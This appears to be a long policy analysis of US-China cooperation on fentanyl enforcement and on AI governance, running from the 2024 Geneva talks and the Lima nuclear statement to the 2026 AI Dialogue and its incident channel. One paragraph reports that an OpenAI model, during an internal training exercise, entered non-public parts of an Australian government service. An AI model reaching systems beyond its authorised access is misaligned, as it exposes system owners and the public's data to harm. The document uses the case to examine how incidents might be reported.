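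| 22 September 2026 | None | Adds two more |

The test is imperfect because Beijing still had reasons to please Washington. Trump and Xi had apparently agreed in Busan to limit new American tariffs on China to a total of 20%, and reaffirmed the limit in Beijing in May. By summer their officials were discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Trump could also try to restore the old duties, because other laws might justify most of them, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh had pointed out in dissent. The period after the ruling therefore shows that cooperation could continue without a tariff tied to fentanyl, but not how it would fare without the wider trade truce.

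The forced-labour duty was closer to an outside shock, because it had nothing to do with drugs. It helped raise the average American tariff on Chinese goods to 27.2% on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Chinese police went ahead with a joint drug case about three weeks later. But the new duty was within the 20% limit, so Beijing had less cause to treat it as a breach of the truce.

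### Joint cases in 2026

Many claims of success in 2026 come from Chinese officials speaking through state media, which have an interest in showing that China helps when Washington treats it with respect. In June, for instance, Wei said that American scholars had published articles in *Science* and other journals crediting China's efforts, according to Huanqiu (2026), the Chinese-language site of the *Global Times*. The *Science* paper on a fentanyl shortage had called conclusions about Chinese policy speculative. China says it seized 550.6 tonnes of precursors and related chemicals in 2025, but that national total does not show how much would have gone to North America.

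American officials have confirmed the main joint cases, however, sometimes in warmer terms than the Chinese. *China, US cut off drug trafficking route* (Yang, 2026) reports that in May police arrested two Chinese nationals and three Americans over a smuggling route between the two countries, in operations in Liaoning, Guangdong, Florida and Nevada. The DEA (2026) praised the Chinese ministry's "thorough and swift" work and said it had first presented the case at the February meeting in Colorado. The meeting therefore had at least one practical result, and the arrests came after the tariff had ended.

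In another case, police in Tianjin arrested a suspect surnamed Gong in February, acting on US information. US prosecutors say Gong imported synthetic stimulants into Georgia, sold at least 10 kilograms to an undercover agent and another buyer, and also advertised fentanyl-like drugs. The prosecutors publicly thanked the Narcotics Control Bureau for building its own case (DEA, 2026).

The largest joint case became public in September. American prosecutors had charged two people in Texas and Michigan with soaking paper in synthetic drugs obtained from China and sending it to prison inmates. They then added two Chinese suppliers, Lisa Xing and Zhanwen Song, to the indictment. Chinese police arrested both and 19 other people. The DEA's *Chinese Nationals Arrested in China as Homeland Security Task Force Works* (2026) credited the new FBI working group with helping the two countries cooperate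 and called the results "a major milestone". China's account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026), differs on several points.

| | DEA | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in China | 21 | 21 |
| Seized in China | 475 kg of synthetic cannabinoids | A batch of precursors that China had not scheduled |
| What the American buyers bought | Synthetic drugs | Precursors, which they made into drugs in the United States |
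| Factories | Four illegal sites closed | No mention |
| Origin of the Chinese case | No mention | A US tip in May, which police joined to a case already open |

The American and Chinese accounts of the seizure differ on who was responsible for the drugs. China controls synthetic cannabinoids (drugs that imitate the effects of cannabis) as a class, so the American version implies that illegal factories were operating in China. In the Chinese version, police went beyond what China's control lists required to help the United States, whose own criminals had made the drugs. Both accounts agree that Chinese police arrested 21 people and that the two countries cooperated on the case, so these are the safest facts to rely on. The defendants have not been convicted.

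These cases are weak evidence of whether fentanyl has become harder to make. Gong's case mainly concerned stimulants, and the September seizure was of synthetic cannabinoids, according to the American account. A separate American prosecution reflects less well on Beijing. In 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against two Chinese companies and six Chinese citizens over an alleged fentanyl conspiracy. They allegedly sought American buyers for illegal cutting agents, which dealers mix into the drug, and part of the alleged conduct took place between July 2025 and January 2026. Patel nonetheless said the operation was "new groundbreaking cooperation" with China, according to Fox News' *Patel says China to tighten controls on fentanyl chemicals* (2026). The newsletter The Bureau found that the companies' websites were still online, in *US Indictment Says China's Fentanyl Suppliers Engineered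 Addiction Through Cartels*.

Traffickers also keep changing their ingredients. The DEA's 2025 threat assessment reported that medetomidine, a sedative, had begun to appear in the fentanyl supply. On 22 September 2026, China's narcotics commission warned companies that criminals might divert medetomidine, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The warning is weaker than a permit requirement, but it suggests that Chinese regulators are paying attention to the American market.

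### Pressure or payment

Supporters of the tariffs can argue that China did more after them than before. In 2024, quiet talks helped get China to schedule three fentanyl precursors, which it was already obliged to do. After the tariffs, China created a permit system specifically for North America and extended it to 18 chemicals. Liu, who criticises tariffs as a tool, accepted that the pressure made fentanyl a top bargaining issue and may have sped up Chinese controls. American officials recognised "progress in ending the flow of fentanyl precursors" in their summaries of the May 2026 summit.

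But quiet diplomacy had achieved more than this comparison suggests, including tougher enforcement than adding a name to a list. In November 2024, before any fentanyl tariff, the Justice Department indicted Hubei Aoks and several of its employees over precursors. China's police told the department that they had made arrests and that the company had been dissolved.

The dates also fit an exchange better than simple pressure. The 20% tariff was in force for almost eight months before China agreed to the permit system, and it agreed only when Washington offered to halve the tariff. Threatening exporters may have made Beijing willing to negotiate, but the tariff cut was part of what China got in return for cooperating. The Biden administration had also made a concession to get cooperation when it took the police institute off the Entity List. Trump's concession was to reduce a tariff he had imposed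 himself. Apart from the damage that the tariffs and China's retaliation did in the meantime, this was a smaller sacrifice for the United States than giving up something it already valued.

The more sceptical reading is that China has taken small steps in exchange for tariff relief and good summits, and can stop at any time. It announced new controls just after the Busan and Beijing summits and just before the Washington one. Adding entries to a control list is easy for a government, and officials can weaken the controls without a public announcement by approving more permits or inspecting fewer parcels. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the extent of cooperation would depend on whether each side gave the other's needs equal weight, a politer version of the condition Wang Yi put to Kerry in 2021.

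The police work fits the sceptical reading less well. Arrests and prison sentences are hard to reverse, and Chinese police made some of the arrests between summits. Beijing also got something besides tariff relief. In April 2026 the United States handed over a Chinese drug fugitive for the first time in recent years. China had long wanted such transfers. In 1988 its police intercepted heroin hidden in dead goldfish bound for the United States, and later sent a suspect there as a witness. The suspect received asylum in 1990, and Washington has since tied Chinese extradition requests to legal and political differences, according to Fulcrum. Xinhua reported that by August 2026 American authorities had handed over two suspects that year, and that China had returned an American wanted for serious violent crimes.

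Zha concludes in the Fulcrum article that drug cooperation is viable "even without progress on high-level political matters". That is plausible for the exchange of tips and suspects, which continued in February 2025 while the two governments were imposing tariffs on each other. It is less convincing for the export permit system. China made every addition to it around a meeting of the two presidents, so these controls still seem to depend on the wider relationship.

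Neither reading establishes whether the controls work. Liu told Congress in June 2026 that evidence of sustained results was still limited, and proposed judging China by how many permits it refuses, shipments it seizes, sellers it prosecutes and payments it blocks. These figures would also show whether enforcement weakens between summits.

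## The first official AI talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI and to set up a counternarcotics group. By the end of 2024, the counternarcotics and climate groups had each held two senior meetings, but there had been only one round of AI talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, the two presidents nevertheless agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

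### Who went to Geneva

About nine officials from each government talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

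Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, also names the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

American analysts have since complained that Beijing sent the wrong people. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade.

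The official lists only partly support the complaint. Yang's job was managing relations with the United States, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as diplomacy. But three of the bodies represented in his delegation oversee China's technology industry or its internet, although they may have sent generalists. A complaint about seniority would be weaker still, because the Americans had not sent very senior people either. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024) described their leaders as "mid-tier officials".

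### What each side wanted to discuss

Before the meeting, a senior American official told reporters that Washington wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, especially the most advanced systems, and expected no particular agreements. The Americans also planned to object to the Chinese military's growing use of AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The official ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies", which included the chip controls, "are not up for negotiation", CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported.

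Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese officials treated the danger of AI escaping human control as an academic question and quickly turned to export controls.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they found extreme risks rather abstract because Chinese companies were focused on using AI in industry. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, was more skeptical of this apparent lack of interest. He said that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China had not fallen behind by choice.

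Beijing's suspicion had some basis. The United States was asking China to discuss the dangers of very powerful AI while denying it the processors needed to build such systems. Biden had also restricted American investment in China's AI industry in August 2023. To Beijing, a safety limit agreed under those conditions could look like a way to make the American lead permanent. This was substantive linkage, and it dominated the AI channel's first meeting.

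Washington could have offered a concession in return for cooperation, as it had on fentanyl six months earlier, when it took one police institute off the Entity List. Singer writes that in 2024 it rejected "chips for safety", a proposal under which the United States would ease chip controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. That would have been a much larger concession, because Washington could not easily recover advanced processors once a Chinese company had them.

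### Poor preparation or a real disagreement

Ryan Hass, a former American official who now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed both sides for not settling the agenda beforehand, and said they arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for.

The two governments' accounts of the Woodside summit had already shown this difference. Before Geneva, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* had warned that the new channel could become another forum for the "ritual airing of grievances". It advised Beijing not to use the channel to contest chip controls and Washington not to use it to condemn Chinese surveillance.

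Each government still complained about the other. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) pointed out that the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but did not specify the misuse. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. It also called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance, whereas the White House spoke of building global consensus on safe and trustworthy systems. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cited observers who accused Washington of an "obsession" with treating AI as a field of competition.

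Both sides called the talks constructive. China's account added that both recognised AI's risks and opportunities, but neither account announced another meeting.

Better preparation might have kept the talks to fewer subjects, but it would not have removed the disagreement over chips. The Americans clearly expected that disagreement, since they had told reporters in advance that they would not negotiate about it.

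### Why no second round followed

Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to a Xinhua report in China Daily. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) lists AI safety and risk among the subjects on which they discussed "next steps". The second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

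A general breakdown in relations cannot explain why the AI channel lapsed, because relations were fairly steady in 2024. Biden announced tariffs on Chinese clean technology on the day of the Geneva meeting, yet the climate and counternarcotics groups both met again afterwards. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued a week after Geneva that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the state of the wider relationship. But the larger problem was probably the subject of the talks, because the two governments had not agreed on what they were meeting to discuss.

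The American side then lost interest with the change of president. Sullivan said he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it did not seem particularly interested and took a "far more laissez-faire" approach to AI. China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. The two sides did not discuss it in depth or hold follow-up talks, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which Remler wrote with Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

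Xiao Qian, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in September 2026 that the United States and China had held no formal dialogue on AI for two years. Neither government appears to have announced a suspension. In this respect the AI talks resembled the climate channel in 2025, but the climate channel had produced several joint texts, while the Geneva talks produced none.

### One sentence in Lima

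Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

The rivalry was as evident in Lima as in Geneva. Xi complained about American export controls in his opening remarks, and Biden defended them. Sullivan told reporters afterwards that neither position was a surprise, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

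The Brookings roadmap had already suggested a common understanding that only humans should make launch decisions as an early win for the AI channel. In *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024), Paul Scharre of CNAS said the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved in any use of nuclear weapons, but China's military had made no such pledge. Scharre called such a pledge "a low bar to clear". According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), China first made such a statement in Lima.

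MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government thought it wise, for its own reasons, to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. On this account, they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy itself. The result was two parallel declarations of the same policy. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this as a model for later AI talks, drawing on the Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan's proposal that the two countries discuss and act on AI safety "in parallel".

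In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls a harder negotiation that took more than a year, partly because Beijing distrusts American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China would be seen to differ from its partner if it agreed. Sullivan has an interest in presenting the nuclear statement as hard-won, but there is other evidence that Beijing's public position moved. A reporter in Lima reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan did not dispute this, and replied that the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside but had it now.

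Separating the policy from its announcement makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. There is no sign that China ever planned to let a computer launch its missiles, so MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that the talks did not change how either country would use its weapons. But a government can favour a restraint and still resist declaring it alongside a rival, especially if the declaration embarrasses a friend. Beijing seems to have taken the year to become willing to make such a declaration.

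### What the sentence left out

The Lima sentence does not mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph on the subject. It leaves undefined both "human control" and the point at which "the decision to use" begins. On a literal reading, a president keeps control of the decision even when ordering a strike within minutes because software has reported incoming missiles. The wording therefore leaves each military free to use AI in early warning, intelligence analysis and target selection, any of which could shape what its president believes.

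The presidents also did not provide for verification, name officials to work out the details, or set a date for further talks. Sullivan acknowledges that verification would be difficult in any case, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily establish what an algorithm does. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, warns that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently. In 2026, Remler and Stokes were still proposing that experts from both governments work out what human control means in practice.

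Sullivan acknowledged in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and said "you need to start somewhere". That is a fair defence of the statement as a first step, but his view of the risk also means that the statement averted little immediate danger.

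### Why the sentence was easier than the forum

The Geneva channel was meant to cover the risks of AI in general, and AI is tied to chips, surveillance, weapons and trade, so each government could raise its main grievance and claim it was relevant. The question of who decides to launch a nuclear weapon is much narrower. Chip controls have no direct bearing on it, so Beijing could keep objecting to them and still agree to the nuclear statement on the same day.

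The Lima statement also required much less of the two governments. A forum lasts only if officials on both sides keep calling meetings, and after January 2025 the American side did not want to. A declaration needs no meetings and survives a change of president unless somebody withdraws it, though this is partly because it obliges nobody to do anything new. It is hard to judge whether the commitments in the Lima statement have been carried out, because outsiders cannot see what either military is doing.

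The failed forum may still have helped produce the nuclear statement. The officials in Geneva stressed a shared wish to avoid a nuclear war triggered by a computer, according to The Japan Times, and Sullivan says they identified areas of risk that needed further work. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also held unofficial expert talks on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit those meetings with helping to make the Geneva talks possible.

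Two people in the AI industry told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that industry insiders were advising the Trump administration to seek targeted deals on specific risks, like the one on nuclear weapons, rather than a single sweeping agreement.

### The statement under Trump

Sullivan said in Lima that he had received no assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement. Trump does not appear to have withdrawn from it since. In May 2026 Remler and Stokes urged him to reaffirm it, which suggests that he had not yet done so.

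Former negotiators think nuclear risk is still worth discussing. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China to rate 12 possible topics for AI talks. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive discussion: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts, and the Lima statement may have made nuclear risk look more promising. Six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

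## The AI Dialogue of 2026

After a single round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the two governments had no official AI channel until Trump and Xi revived the idea in May 2026. Diplomats and security advisers had run the Geneva talks, but the new ones were led by the officials who negotiate tariffs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. By late September they had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for either government to alert the other to a serious AI incident.

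### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. While the leaders were meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of this lead.

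China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House did not formally announce the dialogue at the time, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But Bessent named talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment.

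The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, collected Chinese views of what the talks should cover. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, wanted a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda than Bessent's. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposed narrower work, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured incident reporting, but warned that China would not accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone. The two scholars do not speak for the government, but both had suggested something like the incident channel four months before the presidents agreed to it.

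The summit took place during several disputes, including one about AI. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Washington had also sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces.

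Bessent said the AI talks could start within four to eight weeks. Beijing did not confirm this timetable, and the first talks came about four months later.

### The New York talks of 20 September

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng in New York three days before Xi began a state visit to the United States. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade, with a single sentence on AI at the end.

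Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that on 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, which had just completed its eighth round. He probably meant that AI was new to the trade talks, since the two governments had already discussed it in Geneva.

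Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). He said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to Jake Sullivan, the Chinese side tended to see American safety proposals as traps in 2024. The notification proposal was easier to accept because it doesn't limit what either country can build.

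### One agreement in two versions

Trump gave little public sign that an agreement was coming. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the [Department of Justice]!" Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the development of AI must always be under human control.

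Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy did not match. But Trump could approve both a dialogue and an alert line and still refuse new rules, because neither restricts American companies.

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and Beijing published a list of eight outcomes the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which are almost the same.

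| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
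| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted the New York talks as the first. Only the American deadline would have allowed a meeting in October.

The choice of terms could matter more. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses the new term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If American officials read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense, they could withhold alerts that Beijing expected. After the leaders' next meeting, in November, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US,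 China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Beijing's list puts AI seventh, after trade and drug enforcement. The drug item reports results, including dozens of suspects caught in the two countries, while the AI item contains only plans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Beijing soon described the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

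### What the incident channel would carry

The official texts contain a promise of a channel for AI incidents but no definition of an incident. In September, Bessent described the channel's scope as incidents related to national security, and in November as serious incidents involving either government's "SI models". A criminal's use of a Chinese model to attack an American hospital might count under the September description. It is less clear whether it would count under the November description, because the model could be working as its developer intended.

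A recent case shows how hard it will be to draw the line. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model from the American developer OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the same thing happened on a Chinese ministry's computers, Washington would have to decide whether to alert Beijing, which would then have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

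Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. A technical failure could therefore look like an attack. LaRoche pointed to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder it. EconoTimes reported both views on 17 November, when the channel's staffing and alert thresholds were still not public.

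The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government said in its summary which communication line would carry a warning about a military AI system.

Some AI industry leaders wanted much more. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They should then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts and have not announced any means of verification, so each would have to trust the other to report its own failures.

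### Why the choice of officials matters

Neither government appears to have explained why the trade negotiators took on AI. The simplest explanation is that the negotiators already met often and both presidents trusted them. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, but its commerce ministry announced the first talks in September.

Under the arrangement, senior officials discuss AI regularly. The Geneva channel lapsed after one meeting, whereas the trade mechanism had reached its eighth round when it took up AI. The people in charge are also much more senior than the American officials in Geneva. Biden's team took more than a year to secure one sentence on nuclear weapons, but Bessent raised the notification proposal with a vice-premier on 20 September, and by 26 September both governments had announced that the presidents had agreed to a channel.

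The main risk is that AI becomes one more item to trade, because the officials who discuss it also bargain over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. In July, Bessent used a high-level call to press China on rare earths and farm purchases, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). A person familiar with those talks said Washington had also complained repeatedly through the trade channel about Chinese measures meant to deter American national security actions. A negotiator who wants movement on any of these subjects could use tactical linkage and hold back on AI.

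Chip controls make this more likely. Roytburg reported that loosening them was one of Xi's top requests for the September summit. China's commerce ministry represents Beijing on both chip controls and the trade mechanism, so its officials have good reason to raise the two together. Bessent cannot settle the question alone, because the US Commerce Department writes the chip rules and he has acknowledged differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over them. But he has more influence over the question than Kerry had over the solar sanctions.

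The arrangement also ties AI to the trade truce, which lasts until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He will have to keep an AI safety channel open while fighting a tariff war. Technical knowledge is another concern, as it was in Geneva, because both sides have put finance and trade officials in charge. Specialists may have come with them to New York, but the Chinese reports name only the senior negotiators.

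No public evidence yet shows that either side has exchanged an AI commitment for a trade concession. The published texts list AI separately from tariffs and don't make either depend on the other.

### Friction before Shenzhen

In October the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition" on 20 October, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Preparations continued despite the order for the leaders' next meeting, due on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

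On 10 November, Bessent gave his fullest account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He warned that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

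The agenda had grown a good deal since May, when Bessent spoke mainly of keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. Comparing tests is more demanding because a thorough test can reveal what a model can do and where it is weak. China's public summary did not mention testing or any other specific work, so the longer agenda had so far come only from the American side.

On 16 November, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries would affect the summit. Spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said the two sides remained in contact about the leaders' meeting, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

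### The chip measures of 16 November

On the same day, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls with an interim rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology". Chinese companies had been renting advanced American processors in other countries' data centres to train AI models.

The rule requires American licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China also have 90 days to obtain a licence or face further restrictions, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). Officials will decide on the applications case by case.

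EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the US rule's threshold for certain data-centre access as 12 million TPP (total processing performance), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which date from 2022, would reach that total. The rule applies based on where a customer's ultimate parent company is located, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

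Beijing replied on 17 November through two ministries. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the United States had departed from the presidents' consensus and should return to consultation. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

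Neither ministry named a countermeasure or threatened to leave the AI Dialogue. By contrast, Beijing announced eight countermeasures within days of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. This time it had good reasons for restraint. Xi was about to host the region's leaders, and the trade truce and planned tariff cuts mattered more to China than protesting. The 90-day period also gave Beijing time to seek changes before the renting rule took full effect.

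### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The meeting went ahead despite the chip measures and the abrupt resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had stepped down over a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the accusation a smear. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter in which Xi met Trump at the airport and Trump predicted that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

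Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that the two sides agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but its summary doesn't list any. At the APEC meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

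The meeting shows that relations between the leaders could withstand a new chip rule. It is weaker evidence that the AI Dialogue could, because cancelling a summit that Xi was hosting would have hurt Beijing far more than postponing a session between officials. Unlike the usual outside shock, the rule also concerned AI directly, so officials in the dialogue will have to deal with its effects, whereas methane experts never had to deal with Taiwan.

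By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. On 17 November the exchange was still due but had no separate date. Officials may have met privately, or the session may have been postponed. The two governments may also regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. In an hour-long meeting that also had to cover Iran, trade and Taiwan, the presidents would have had little time to compare methods of testing AI models.

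### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November, after returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC about the most notable result from Shenzhen: Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement because it had "nothing to do with competition".

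Bessent combined this clear statement of compartmentalization with a defence of the chip controls. In the same interview he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. He also said that the rule had curtailed remote access to advanced chips. The H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, and Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to develop its own chips. If those orders stay low, offering to sell more H200s would give Washington little bargaining power. Remote access would matter more to Beijing, because Chinese developers were already using it.

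Bessent's claim that the military understanding is separate from competition is only partly convincing. Both countries can keep a person in charge of major operations without slowing their AI research. But armed forces want autonomous systems largely because machines react faster than people, so a country that promises to wait for a human could give up a military advantage. Each side would want some assurance that the other was keeping the same promise.

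The scope is also uncertain. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of not launching a "major military operation" without human involvement. The broadest version would apply to a single drone choosing a target, while the narrowest would allow that drone to act alone if the strike was not part of a major operation, or if a person had approved the operation as a whole.

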